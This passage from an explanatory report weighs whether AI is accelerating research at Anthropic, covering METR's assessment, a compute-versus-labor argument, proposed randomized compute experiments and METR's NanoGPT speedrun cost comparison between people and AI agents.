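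80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's reasoning that new data or hiring may have started the speedup at Anthropic but can't explain why it lasted. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

Experimental compute could also be a cause, even if training compute is ruled out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs triple, compute accounts for 45% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale. After accounting for growth in research compute, he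 estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. The exponents are assumptions, but the objection holds for any formula that gives compute substantial weight.

### Experiments that could settle these points

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves a model. The budgets need to be random because companies normally give more compute to teams with promising ideas. If teams with a tenth of the compute made nearly as much progress, fixed hardware would be a weaker limit on automated research. They also want to test how well methods found in small training runs work in large ones, though a test at frontier scale takes as much compute as training a frontier model.

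Cunningham and colleagues propose varying both labor and compute. They concede that this is expensive, and suggest using AI labor in place of human labor, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Suppose the managers answer 1.26×, 1.59× and 2×. The first two gains multiply to give the third, as expected if labor can partly replace compute. Answers of 1.05×, 1.05× and 2× would mean that adding one input does little without adding the other. Managers may guess badly, but even rough answers would help.

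In a smaller experiment, METR added up the dollar cost of human labor, experimental compute and running AI to find the budget at which people and AI agents achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, where people spent about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models were given up to $10,000 each, and the budgets at which they matched people ranged from zero to $3,300. The best model gained about 1.5% in speed. METR considers the figure for people very uncertain.

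The speedrun keeps the training text fixed, so these figures cover only the resources used for algorithm work. A contest that fixed the training recipe and let entrants change only the text could measure the resources used for data work, as long as it recorded the hours, purchases and compute behind every entry, including failed ones.
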